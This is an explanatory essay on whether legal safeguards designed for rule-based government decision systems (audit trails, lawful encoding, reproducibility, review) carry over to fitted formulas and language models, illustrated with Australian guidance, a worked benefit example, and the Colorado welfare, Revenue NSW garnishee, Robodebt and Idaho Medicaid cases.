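# Whether safeguards built for rule engines survive the shift to learned models

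## What the 2004 Australian principles asked of government rule engines

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make official decisions, or to help officials make them, such as who gets a pension and at what rate, how much tax a person owes, and which imported goods need inspection at the border. Most early systems were rule engines, which older texts call expert systems. Lawyers and programmers rewrote a statute as a list of explicit instructions, and a computer applied the list to each person's facts. Each instruction is a business rule, meant to restate a provision of law, policy or procedure. Agencies have since added learned models, programs whose behaviour comes from fitting them to data rather than from written rules. A learned model can be as simple as a regression that turns a person's recorded traits into a score or a sum. It can also be a language model,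 which generates text such as a summary, a draft decision or computer code.

People subject to official decisions have some long-standing protections. The decision must follow the law, somebody must be able to explain it, and another person must be able to review it. From 2004, governments spelled out what these protections require when a computer does part of the work, with rule engines in mind. It is an open question how much of that guidance still works for learned models, and the question is harder to answer because some of it did not work well for rule engines either.

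### Report 46 and the 2007 guide

In November 2004, the Administrative Review Council, which advised Australia's federal government on the law governing officials' decisions, published Report 46, *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*. CIO's *Government review finds humans better experts than software* reported that most federal departments already used rules-based software, with the tax office and the welfare agency Centrelink among the heaviest users. The Council found the software useful and recommended that people keep control of decisions and responsibility for them.

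The Council based its advice on five values: lawfulness, fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency. It had already given the same five to tribunal members in a 2001 guide to their conduct (Perry 2010), so the list was not devised for computers. The Council used these values to derive 27 best-practice principles for designing expert systems.

The principles came from a legal advisory body and did not give project managers day-to-day guidance, so in 2007 four federal agencies published a Better Practice Guide to fill the gap. John McMillan, who was Commonwealth Ombudsman and a member of the Council, launched it that April. *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making* (McMillan, 2007) described the guide as meant for system designers and business analysts as much as lawyers, with a checklist of 120 questions. Complaints to his office about federal agencies had already shown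 McMillan that systems sent conflicting letters to the same address, merged the files of unrelated people, or went on paying someone long after the entitlement had ended.

### The veterans' compensation system

The guide included an admiring case study of the Compensation Claims Processing System at the Department of Veterans' Affairs. The system handled claims from lodgement to payment and guided officers through over 2,000 pages of legislation and over 9,700 rules. The department estimated that 30 per cent fewer officers were deciding 30 per cent more claims, which comes to about 86 per cent more claims per officer. It also estimated that decision time had fallen by 60 per cent and that savings were more than 60 per cent. McMillan also reported better consistency, but gave no figure for it and did not say how many of the faster decisions were correct.

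Burgess, Cremen and colleagues (1994), in *CCPS*, explained how the system worked. They built it as employees of SoftLaw, so their enthusiasm should be treated with some caution, but their damning account of the old manual process draws largely on the Auditor-General's findings. A claim passed through at least nine stages. Acceptance rates for disability claims ranged from 55 to 68 per cent across six offices, and neither demography nor geography explained the spread. Veterans appealed more than 30 per cent of decisions, and about 40 per cent of those appeals changed the result, so roughly one decision in eight was changed on appeal.

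To automate any of this, the department first had to write down policy that had never existed in a usable form. It produced Statements of Principle for the 130 most commonly claimed medical conditions, each listing the ways military service could have led to the condition. SoftLaw then modelled the Statements as numbered rules. Under one line of the hepatitis B Statement, for example, the disease counts as service-related if the veteran had an organ transplant, without adequate screening for the virus, to treat a condition that service had caused. Rule 2346 restates this as four conditions: the veteran had a transplant (2365), it came before the onset of hepatitis B (2366), it treated an identifiable illness or injury (2367), and that illness is causally connected to the veteran's service (2369). Rule 2369 breaks down into inadequate screening of the organ (2370) and an illness causally related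 to operational service (2371).

Those rules were attractive because anyone can check them against the policy line by line. But the builders marked condition 2371 as a "base level fact", meaning that the chain stops there and the program takes a yes or a no, even though whether service caused an illness is about the hardest question in the claim. An officer could run the earlier illness through its own set of rules, if the department had written one, but every chain eventually ends in an answer that a person supplied.

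The chain of causes linking a condition to service could be long. Pancreatitis counts as service-related if gallstones caused it and service caused the gallstones; gallstones count if cirrhosis of the liver caused them and service caused the cirrhosis. The law obliged the department to rule out every such route before it refused a claim, whether or not the veteran had raised it, and for some conditions that meant looking into more than seven others. Before the software was ready, the department sent the Statements out on paper and asked officers to apply them by hand, and the gap between offices widened. Burgess and colleagues gave no numbers for this, but it is the best argument for the software in their paper, because it suggests that officials could not follow all the branches unaided, even with clear written rules.

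### Four safeguards

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office most recently revised the guide in March 2025, with the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department. That edition, *Automated Decision Making* (2025), keeps much of the original framework. Four of its safeguards matter for what came afterwards.

Lawful encoding means that the system applies the law correctly and that the law allows a computer to do so. The Ombudsman's office wants business rules to follow the statute's structure closely and to cite it down to the subsection, so that a reader can compare each rule with the Act. An agency that worked from a policy manual must also check the manual against the Act, since legislation prevails over policy. The method assumes that the program has parts that correspond to parts of the Act.

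Hand-written rules do not guarantee the match. Hogan-Doran (2017), in *Computer says "no"*, set out four places where the Council expected mistakes:

- The relevant provisions may lie scattered through one Act or several.
- Conditions may combine with "and", with "or", or with exceptions.
- Some terms are hard to interpret.
- The statute may leave a choice to the official.

The Ombudsman's office adds that publishing the business rules does not show whether the code applies them correctly, and it recommends that policy staff run test cases whose answers they already know. Australia's Robodebt scheme also used explicit rules. It averaged people's yearly earnings across fortnights, even though the law required each fortnight to be assessed separately.

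Legal permission to automate a decision is separate from accuracy. Under section 495A of the Migration Act, for example, the minister may arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, which then legally count as the minister's own. According to drafting guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025), which writes federal bills, Parliament's scrutiny committees generally expect primary legislation to identify which decisions an agency may automate.

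An audit trail is a record from which an outsider can reconstruct how an agency reached one decision. Under the Australian guide, the system generates the trail automatically from the business rules and how they interact with the facts of the case. The trail should identify the legal authority for the decision, every decision point, and who changed the record and when, and users should not be able to alter it. Where an official exercised judgment, the system should record the official's reasoning. A statement of reasons, the written explanation of findings, evidence and law that a person may be owed, can draw on the trail, and officials may edit the statement into plainer language. They may leave a long calculation out of the statement as long as the trail holds every element and the agency can produce it on request.

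Most of this takes almost no extra work with a rule engine. The program has to apply rules to get an answer, so a log of those rules is most of an explanation.

Reproducibility means that the same facts under the same version of the system give the same result, now or years later. The Ombudsman's office says a system should be able to keep and rerun earlier versions of its business rules, because laws change and agencies have to make backdated decisions. Justice Melissa Perry of the Federal Court, whom Hogan-Doran quotes, made the same point about transitional provisions, under which an old law still governs some cases after a new one has replaced it. Both took for granted that an unchanged set of rules would return the same answer twice in a row.

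Internal review is reconsideration of a decision by another official of the same agency, before any tribunal or court. The Council had devoted a report to the subject in 2001, which the Attorney-General's Department's *Administrative Review Council publications* lists as a framework for agencies. Many statutes provide for some kind of review. Where a statute does not, the Ombudsman's office tells agencies to offer a review by a staff member. The reviewer should have access to the business rules and to whatever reasoning the first official recorded. The idea is that the reviewer goes through the decision step by step and can identify which step went wrong.

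That picture depends on reviewers being willing to question the computer's answer. McMillan told the 2007 launch that officers tend to believe the answer an IT system gives them, even when a data-entry error caused it. The legal basis is not fully settled either. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel suggested in 2025 that agencies consider not automating the review of other decisions at all. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) covers laws that let an official replace the computer's decision with a new one. It leaves the people who commission each bill to work out whether a tribunal can then review the new decision on its merits, and how the power fits with any duty on that official to review a colleague's decision personally.

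### Why the Council kept discretion away from the machine

Discretion is a choice or judgment that the law leaves to the official making the decision. The usual sign is the word "may". Other signs are a list of options, a broad standard such as "fit and proper person" or "the public interest", and a requirement that the official be satisfied of something before acting. In all these cases the facts alone do not determine the answer, because the official decides how much weight to give each one.

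Hogan-Doran reproduces the Council's four principles on discretion. Systems that make decisions, rather than help someone make them, are generally suitable only for decisions without discretionary elements. Expert systems should not automate the exercise of discretion. They may assist an officer who exercises it, but should not fetter the officer by recommending or steering towards an outcome. Any information they give the officer for this purpose must accurately reflect law and policy.

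In law, an official "fetters" a discretion by applying a fixed policy without looking at the merits of the particular case, and a court can set aside the resulting decision. A rule engine applies a fixed policy to everyone, so an agency that uses one to exercise a discretion repeats this legal error with every claim. Hogan-Doran adds that a court may treat a predetermined outcome as bias, and that a mistake in an early automated step can invalidate a final decision that a human made.

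Read literally, the principle against recommending rules out any score or draft that nudges an officer towards refusal in a discretionary case. The 2025 edition of the guide is looser, because the Ombudsman's office lists recommending a decision among the ordinary uses of an automated system. The office still reports the Council's view and the reasons for it, but notes that the courts have given no clear guidance on whether a person must exercise every discretion. It advises agencies to avoid automating discretions until they have independent external legal advice.

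The line between rule and judgment was never as clear as the principles suggest. For veterans who had served overseas, the legal test was whether the facts raised a "reasonable hypothesis" linking the disability to war service, which would ordinarily be a matter of judgment. The department turned the test into a list of accepted links because the Auditor-General had found that case-by-case discretion made consistency hard to achieve. A claim that matched none of them could then fail. Whether the list was sensible guidance or a fetter on officers' discretion depends on how willing they were to look beyond it.

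### One claim, three kinds of system

To illustrate the differences, suppose an Act creates a heating supplement. Under section 12, a person qualifies for a given fortnight if they (a) are 67 or over, (b) earned no more than $900 in that fortnight, and (c) live alone. Section 13 sets the rate at $60, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $800. Under section 14, the department may pay someone who fails the earnings test if special circumstances make refusal unreasonable.

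Mrs Doyle, 70, claims for the fortnight beginning 3 March. Her employer's payroll report shows $920. Her grandson sleeps at her house three nights a week and has some of his post sent there.

A rule engine has three main parts, as the 2007 guide explained: a base of business rules, an inference engine that draws conclusions from them, and an interface that puts questions to the user. The inference engine can work backwards. It starts from the conclusion in question (is the supplement payable?), finds the rule that would establish it, and looks at that rule's conditions. If another rule settles a condition, it moves to that rule, and if none does, it displays a question for the officer. It can also work forwards, from the known facts to whatever follows from them. Mrs Doyle's claim leaves this trace:

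| Provision | Condition | Fact and where it came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s 12(a) | Aged 67 or over | 70, from date of birth on claim form | Met |
| s 12(b) | Earned no more than $900 | $920, from payroll report | Not met |
| s 12(c) | Lives alone | "Yes", entered by officer | Met |
| s 12 | All three conditions met | From the rows above | Not payable |

A reviewer can go straight to the second row. Mrs Doyle produces a payslip showing that $100 of the $920 was holiday pay earned in an earlier fortnight. The reviewer changes 920 to 820, reruns the version of the rules in force on 3 March, and gets a grant of $50. If a programmer had typed 800 instead of 900 for the limit, the reviewer could also catch that by checking section 12(b) of the Act. Section 14 stays outside the program, and an officer decides it. The trace is weakest in the third row, where somebody decided that a person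 whose grandson stays three nights a week still lives alone. It records the "yes" but not the reasoning, unless the designers made the officer write that down.

Now suppose the agency uses a fitted formula. An analyst takes 20,000 claims that officers have already decided and has a computer search for the weights that best separate the grants from the refusals. Say the search ends here:

score = 6.0 + 0.1 × (years over 67) − 0.6 × (earnings in hundreds of dollars) − 0.9 × (1 if records show another adult at the address, otherwise 0)

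A standard conversion, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into an estimated probability that an officer would have granted the claim. The agency refuses any claim below 0.5. Mrs Doyle is three years over 67 and earned 9.2 hundreds, and her grandson's post puts a second adult at her address. Her score is 6.0 + 0.3 − 5.52 − 0.9 = −0.12, which gives a probability of 0.47, so the agency refuses her claim.

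The record here is complete in its way, and anyone with a calculator can reproduce the result in ten years' time. A reviewer can also fix a wrong fact, since correcting the earnings to $820 raises the probability to 0.62. But the reviewer cannot check the formula against the Act, because no weight restates a provision and the $900 limit appears nowhere in the formula. If the grandson had his post sent elsewhere, Mrs Doyle's probability on the original $920 would be 0.69, and the agency would pay her even though her recorded earnings disqualify her. The formula lets a good value on one trait make up for a bad value on another, which section 12 does not allow. The weights also carry forward whatever the officers did in those 20,000 cases, including their mistakes. A sensible agency would keep section 12 as rules and use the formula, if at all, to choose which claims to check.

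Last, the agency gives a language model the text of the Act, the claim form, the payroll report, the payslip and a note of a telephone call, and instructs it to draft a decision. The software splits this input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of numbers that its developer fitted to a vast amount of text. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the draft is finished.

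The letter may well be good. It might include the holiday pay from the payslip, which neither of the other systems could do because nobody had given them a field for it. It might discuss the grandson in a full paragraph and raise section 14 unprompted. If the agency was careful, the record consists of the file, the instruction, the exact version of the model, the settings and the draft, with no row for section 12(b). The model generated the reasons token by token, as it did the result, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons produced the refusal. A second run can produce a different letter, since the software usually picks among the likelier tokens partly at random. A reviewer can still check the letter against the Act and the payslip, as they would a letter from a human colleague, whose brain leaves no record of its reasoning either.

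The underlying difference, according to the Australian consultant Roger Clarke, is that a rule base describes a field of problems, while the builders of a neural network do not necessarily begin by modelling the problem carefully. Neural networks are the kind of learned model that includes language models.

### The 2025 edition

The Ombudsman's office knows that agencies no longer use only rule engines. It defines automated systems as ranging from traditional rules-based systems to tools that "predict and deliberate, including through the use of machine learning". The 2019 edition, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making*, also mentioned prediction, so the idea predates 2025.

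The later pages of the 2025 edition have not been updated to match its definition. They keep a heading on modelling the business rules from the checklist summary for the original guide, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision-Making* (2007). Under that heading, legislation must authorise each rule. The section on versions covers only the business rules. The audit trail is still to come from those rules, and agencies are to keep them in a form that people outside IT can readily understand. An official applying the 2025 checklist to Mrs Doyle's formula would have to answer whether the business rules mimic the structure and detail of the legislation, and whether every key decision point links to a provision, but neither question applies to a weight of −0.6 on earnings.

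The guide mentions machine learning elsewhere, mostly in its pages on privacy. The Ombudsman's office warns that data analytics can create personal information with an inherent bias, and that agencies may have little opportunity to verify data they collect from many sources. It tells agencies to review their algorithms regularly and refers anyone who uses AI to a separate federal policy, which requires agencies to name accountable officials and publish a statement about their approach to AI. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act also requires organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they substantially automate and the kinds of personal information they use for them. These measures provide useful information about an agency, but they would not explain why Mrs Doyle did not get her $50.

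A fair part of the guide can apply to learned models if "business rules" is read broadly to mean whatever logic the system has. An agency can test a learned model on cases with known answers, name a responsible official, offer a review by a member of staff, and plan in advance how to repair an error that affects thousands of people at once. The broad reading fails for the audit trail, because the guide specifies what the trail should contain and a learned model has none of that material. The checklist is not mandatory, and the Australian Government Architecture, a federal catalogue of digital policies and standards, only encourages agencies to apply the guide.

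Technology that arrived after 2004 explains only part of this. For Report 46, the Council listed the expert systems that federal agencies were using or proposing to use, and McMillan read out much of the list at the 2007 launch. Many entries were predictable, such as tax rates, family benefits and veterans' pensions. But the list also included a risk assessment for ballast water that ships discharge in Australian waters, a system to evaluate commercial tenders, another to trigger consideration of sanctions against a nursing home, and a ranking of defence officers eligible for promotion. Explicit rules may well have driven all of these systems, but no section of an Act sets out which of two majors should rank higher.

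## Rule engines that got the law wrong: Colorado, New South Wales and Robodebt

The main advantage of a rule engine is that people can check its rules against the law. But agencies have run rule engines for years without anyone checking the rules, or without acting on what a check found. Programmers in Colorado copied welfare law into software incorrectly. A debt collector in New South Wales let software exercise a power that Parliament had given to an official. The software behind Australia's Robodebt scheme worked as its designers intended, but the rule it applied contradicted the statute.

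### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

In September 2004, Colorado launched a computer system to decide who qualified for food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. State programmers wrote the policy into "decision tables", and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them. Eligibility workers entered the facts of each case and finalised the result.

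The American law professor Danielle Keats Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), counted more than 900 incorrect rules that programmers had put into the system by April 2007. She worked largely from the state's own release notes, which described each correction. Some of the rules hurt applicants and others overpaid them:

- The software refused Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law.
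- It refused Medicaid to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility".
- It cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to a Colorado statute.
- It gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours to qualify.

Colorado's error rate for food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9 per cent before the launch to 7.4 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 per cent. The state auditor later found at least one error in 72 per cent of a sample of food stamp applications and 41 per cent of a sample of Medicaid cases. Those samples included errors of every kind, and the programmers did not cause all of them, but Citron puts the total number of wrong decisions in the hundreds of thousands and attributes many of them to the tables.

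None of the mistakes in the list is subtle. A welfare lawyer who read the cancer rule next to the statute would have spotted the problem in minutes. But Colorado piloted the system for only 20 days in a few counties, and EDS did not assess whether it complied with the law. A Denver newspaper reported the trouble with the cancer rule in May 2005, but the programmers did not fix it until March 2007.

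Citron attributes errors in translating law into code partly to programmers' lack of policy knowledge and partly to their preference for yes-or-no questions. Federal law, for example, limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to other exceptions, which refer to still more. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Citron doesn't claim this happened in Colorado, but experiments in which people code the same law separately suggest the risk is real. She also notes that officials may have supplied some of the bad rules, since front-line offices often develop unofficial policies that a programmer can then automate.

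The missing audit trail made these errors harder to find. Citron describes a 60-year-old woman who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law treats her as homeless, which can increase her food stamps, and a stay of up to 90 days in someone else's home does not change that. The worker has to pick her living situation from a list in the software and enter whether she is a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy required. The software then classifies her as not homeless. She cannot tell whether the worker misunderstood the stay with her sister, the programmers coded the 90-day rule wrongly, or the answer about begging counted against her.

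A rule engine can easily record what happened in each case, but the Colorado system did not keep an automatic case history and could not list the people it had found ineligible or cut off. Some notices said only "Eligibility Denied". One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months. Citron says that the designers of the Colorado system and of a similar one in Texas could have included an audit trail but chose not to.

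The eligibility workers were supposed to catch mistakes before they reached anyone. Citron attributes their failure mainly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. But the research she cites is about automation in general, and some of her Colorado evidence points the other way. Many workers clearly knew the system was wrong. They could not change its rules, so they entered fictitious data to get around its errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. The state's records therefore contained information that everyone involved knew to be false.

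### What Citron proposed

Many of Citron's remedies resemble the Australian principles, and she cites Australia as a model for audit trails. She wanted every system to record the facts and the actual rule behind each small decision, so that agencies could give people proper reasons. Independent policy experts would write test cases, including unusual ones, with known answers, and agencies would run them before launch, during the rollout and after every change of policy. Vendors would publish their source code. Agencies would teach hearing officers about automation bias and require them to explain in detail why they had relied on a computer's result.

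Citron also wanted to change how American courts decide what procedure a person is owed. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, a court weighs the person's interest and the likely benefit of an extra safeguard against its cost to the government. Having an expert examine the software costs far more than one family's food stamps are worth, so the family will usually lose under this test. She argues that the court should also count the thousands of other people affected by the same faulty rule. Her argument works well for software with explicit rules in particular, because once an expert finds the faulty line, the agency can correct it for everybody.

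Her proposals would not have caught every problem. Test cases work well when the right answer is clear and the testers understand the law, but they are less useful when an agency has adopted the wrong reading of the law and writes the expected answers to match. She wanted the experts to be independent for that reason. Neither testing nor open code establishes whether a computer may make the decision.

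### Revenue NSW and the official who was not there

Revenue NSW, the tax and debt collector for New South Wales, can recover unpaid fines with a garnishee order, which requires a bank to hand over money from the debtor's account. Debtors get no specific warning beforehand, and most find out when they notice that the money has gone.

From January 2016 the agency fully automated these orders. The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021) describes a rule engine that went through the database of unpaid fines and picked one next step for each debtor, favouring steps that were lawful, likely to recover the money and cheap to carry out. If it picked a garnishee order, the debtor joined a queue, and every night the software sent the four largest banks a file of thousands of names. The number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. There were far fewer debtors than orders,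 since the software could send up to sixteen follow-up orders for one person within a year if the first did not recover the full debt.

Some people were left with nothing in their accounts, including people whose only income was welfare. They complained about losing their grocery money. According to the NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021), they did not know that the agency was using automation.

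The legal difficulty came from two words in the state's Fines Act, under which the Commissioner of Fines Administration "may" make a garnishee order, and only if "satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement against the person concerned. The Act lets the Commissioner delegate this power to another public servant and lets the agency serve an order electronically, but no provision expressly allows software to decide whether to make one.

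In December 2018 the Ombudsman formally suggested that Revenue NSW get legal advice about this. When the Ombudsman followed up eleven months later, the agency had not sought any, so the Ombudsman hired barristers. The barristers, James Emmett and Myles Pulsford, advised in October 2020 that the system had been unlawful from early 2016 until March 2019. Being satisfied of something is a mental state, and no authorised person had thought about any of these orders. No one had exercised the choice that "may" implies either, such as whether to send the order to a bank or an employer, or to seize property instead.

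This reasoning applies even if every rule in the engine copied the Act perfectly. A programmer can encode the conditions for an order (the fine is unpaid, the notices have gone out, the time has passed), but meeting those conditions does not mean that an official is satisfied. Testing could not have fixed that. Either Parliament had to change the law, as the federal Parliament did with section 495A of the Migration Act, or an official had to make the decision.

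### A traffic light and a tick box

In March 2019 Revenue NSW put an official back into the process. The software now produced a summary of the day's proposed orders, with a traffic light for each rule. If all the lights were green, the official approved the whole batch. The lights were almost always green, because the software had already used the same rules to choose the names. Emmett and Pulsford doubted that this approval was enough, because an official who just approves whatever is green has not made a decision.

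The agency then changed the summary in stages, adding statements about the legal conditions in May 2021, then fuller explanations of the lights and a box for the official to tick in early 2022. According to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024), lawyers disagreed about whether the revised process was lawful. Emmett, now advising with Erin O'Connor Jardine, concluded in May 2023 that it still did not comply, because nothing showed that the official understood its limits or had thought about the alternatives. Three months later the state's Solicitor General, Michael Sexton, and Zelie Heger advised that the version in use since May 2022 was lawful. In their view, the Act did not require the official to compare a garnishee order with other enforcement options or to read each debtor's file. They considered a ticked box reasonable evidence that the official had read the summary and reached the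 required state of mind.

Both sets of lawyers accepted that an official could decide a batch of cases together, and that rubber-stamping the batch would be unlawful. They disagreed about how much thought the Act requires. The Solicitor General saw no fixed limit on the size of a batch, but conceded that a court might find it artificial to say that someone had considered thousands of people at once. The Ombudsman, Paul Miller, accepted the Solicitor General's advice, partly because an agency can reasonably rely on it. He added a sensible warning about one strand of the argument, which relied on the high volume of decisions. The volume is high because of the software, so it is weak evidence of what Parliament meant in 1996.

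Miller found that the agency had acted contrary to law until March 2019. Its conduct from then until March 2022 was "wrong", a separate category under the Ombudsman's statute, because the system gave officials an incomplete basis for their decisions and did not record those decisions properly. Even a complete log of the rules the earlier software applied would not have been evidence of a lawful decision, because nobody had made one. The Fines Act contains no right to an internal review of a garnishee order, although people could ask for a refund on grounds of hardship.

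Complaints led to practical improvements well before the lawyers had finished. From August 2016 the agency told banks to leave a minimum balance in each account, initially $447.70. In September 2018 it added a learned model to make its rule engine less harsh by sparing people who were likely to be vulnerable. Revenue NSW trained the model on 60,000 people whom staff had already judged eligible for refunds, and reported that it was 96 per cent accurate in a test on 250,000 customers. That figure measures agreement with the agency's own assessments, and the Ombudsman did not investigate the model.

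In *Statement from Revenue CEO Scott Johnston*, Johnston rejected comparisons with Robodebt because the people his agency pursued owed their fines. That important difference limits the injustice in many of these cases, but it does not answer the legal objection, which was about who had decided to take the money. The NSW Government said the agency had committed to implementing all of the 2024 recommendations.

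### How Robodebt's arithmetic worked

Robodebt was the popular name for a federal scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded sharply in 2016. Centrelink compared the earnings people reported each fortnight with the yearly totals employers gave the tax office. If the figures differed, it asked the person to explain. When the person did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the software generally divided the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights in the period of employment and calculated benefits from the result.

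But the law assessed each fortnight separately, and an average does not show what a person earned in any one of them.

Suppose, using simplified figures, a benefit pays $550 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and loses 50 cents of it for each dollar earned above that. Daniel works for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earns $2,000 in each, and claims no benefit. He then loses his job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly receives $550 in each. His employer tells the tax office that he earned $26,000 and gives the whole year as his period of employment.

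The software divides $26,000 by 26 and gets $1,000 a fortnight. It then works out the benefit as 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), which is $100.

| For each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $550 | $100 |
| Benefit paid | $550 | $550 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

Daniel has done nothing wrong, and Centrelink now says that he owes $5,850.

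Averaging can also make a real debt too small. Suppose Daniel had instead claimed the benefit during the 13 fortnights when he was working, and had falsely reported no earnings. At $2,000 a fortnight he was entitled to nothing, so he would owe all $7,150 he had received. The software would still have calculated a debt of $5,850, the same as when he owed nothing, because his yearly total is the same. Averaging is reliable only if earnings were about the same every fortnight, which is least likely for people who move in and out of casual work.

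The first version of the scheme made people disprove these figures, which, as the NSW Ombudsman noted, reversed the onus of proof. Someone who had worked in a café five years earlier had to find the payslips or accept the debt.

### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". By the time the government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, it had wrongly claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected roughly $751 million of it. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court gave those figures when he approved a settlement with the victims in 2021. The Commission reported that the scheme had cost about $971 million to build, run and wind back, and had saved about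 $406 million.

In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet mentioned neither averaging nor the need to change the law. In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave the department draft advice that the practice was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. The Solicitor-General did not advise against the scheme until September 2019. Lawful encoding, as the Australian guide describes it, would have required somebody to trace the averaging rule to a section of an Act, and the department's lawyers had in effect tried this in 2014 and found no such section.

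Review also produced the right answer, but it changed very little. From March 2017, when Terry Carney decided the first of these cases, some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal held that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted each loss and did not appeal. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which, unlike the first level, normally published its decisions. So each ruling removed one person's debt, and the software went on calculating everyone else's in the same way. Internal reviewers could correct a debt when someone brought payslips, but this fixed only the figure and left the rule unchanged.

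Outside oversight also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office investigated the scheme in 2017 and recommended fairer treatment and better communication, but did not resolve whether averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the office during the investigation. It took a court case to stop the scheme. In November 2019 the federal government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for the debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a welfare recipient.

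In Recommendation 17.1 of its report, the Commission asks the federal government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, in which people have a clear path to a review, agencies explain their automation in plain language on their websites, and independent experts can examine the business rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, it asks the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Australian bills from 2026 respond to these recommendations.

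Publishing the averaging rule in 2015 would have given welfare lawyers an earlier chance to object. But critics were attacking it publicly by early 2017, and the government kept using it for almost three more years. Recommendation 17.2 would help only if the new body could make an agency act on unfavourable findings. The recommendation covers technical matters, fairness, bias and ease of use, but does not specifically mention lawfulness, even though Robodebt's central defect was that it was unlawful.

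### Correcting thousands of cases at once

Reproducibility was probably the safeguard that worked best in these systems, but it was also part of the problem, because the same facts under the same rules would give the same wrong answer every time. The software could make Daniel's mistake in every file with a similar pattern of earnings, whereas a careless official might have made it in a few.

The same consistency makes repair easier. Someone can find the faulty line, rewrite it and rerun the cases it affected, without having to work out what an official was thinking. In Daniel's case, the correct calculation with his actual earnings gives $550 for each of the 13 fortnights and no debt. To rerun cases, though, the agency needs the old facts, the old version of the rules and a record of which people each rule affected.

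Colorado had only some of this. Its programmers could correct individual rules, and outsiders can still see from their release notes what was wrong with each one. But the state could not reliably find everyone who had lost benefits, because the system lacked case histories and the fictitious data would have spoiled some of the reruns.

Rerunning the rules would not have addressed the problem at Revenue NSW. Even if they selected exactly the same debtors again, no official had been satisfied of anything when the money was taken. The Ombudsman's 2024 recommendations focused on how the agency should run the system in future.

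Robodebt's victims got the most complete correction. In May 2020 the government promised to refund about $721 million on some 470,000 debts that it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging. The government could identify those debts because averaging was a distinct step in the calculation. It reduced them to zero instead of recalculating them because it had never collected the fortnightly earnings that a lawful calculation needed.

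## Formulas fitted to data: the Idaho disability budgets and the Houston teacher scores

In Colorado and in the Robodebt scheme, a lawyer could compare the faulty rule with the statute and see that they conflicted. Officials in Idaho and Houston used fitted formulas, whose numbers came from a statistical analysis of past cases. No statute set those numbers, so a lawyer could not tell from reading the law whether they were wrong.

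### How Idaho set a care budget

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for home support for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for a place in an institution. About 3,600 people were in the programme when their lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action. The state's health department gives each participant an annual budget, which caps what their carers can bill.

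The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), by Judge B. Lynn Winmill, explains how the department calculated the figure. An assessor interviewed the person, usually with a guardian or relative, and ticked boxes on a six-page form. For toileting, the choices were independent, supervision, assistance and total support. The assessor then typed the answers into a spreadsheet, which started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted a dollar amount for each answer. For a woman known as K.C., the fixed sum in 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The spreadsheet subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94, and then adjusted that total for her other answers.

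*Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (Eppink, 2023), given to a US Senate committee, explains where the dollar values came from. Eppink had represented the plaintiffs since the start and had questioned the department's analyst under oath. The analyst had used statistical software to predict people's spending on care from their assessment answers and past spending. The software calculated the values that gave the best predictions.

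Idaho law authorised a budget of some kind, since it required services to stay "within the determined budget". But it contained no provision that a person of K.C.'s age needs $3,190.68 less care. The programme's own rules set out broad aims, such as keeping people out of institutions and giving them as much independence as possible, which are too general to check that subtraction against. The legislature could have enacted the whole spreadsheet as a schedule to an Act, but that would have made every line match the law without improving the funding of anyone's care.

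The formula also predicted spending, while the programme was meant to meet need. Past spending is a reasonable guide to need for people who could get the care they needed, but a bad one for someone who went without because no carer was available. A formula fitted to spending would predict a low cost of care for that person.

The lawsuit began because budgets had suddenly dropped. The budget of Matthew S., a 40-year-old man living in the community, fell from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's assessor had noted that he would lose skills and independence with fewer services. Christie Mathwig, who needed help around the clock and could not have escaped a wildfire alone, lost 21 per cent of hers. Officials acknowledged that the cuts had followed a rerun of the statistical analysis, which produced new dollar values. When Eppink asked how the department had calculated them, it replied that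 the method was a trade secret. A court ordered disclosure within weeks, and the method turned out to be a fairly basic Excel file with formulas in hidden cells.

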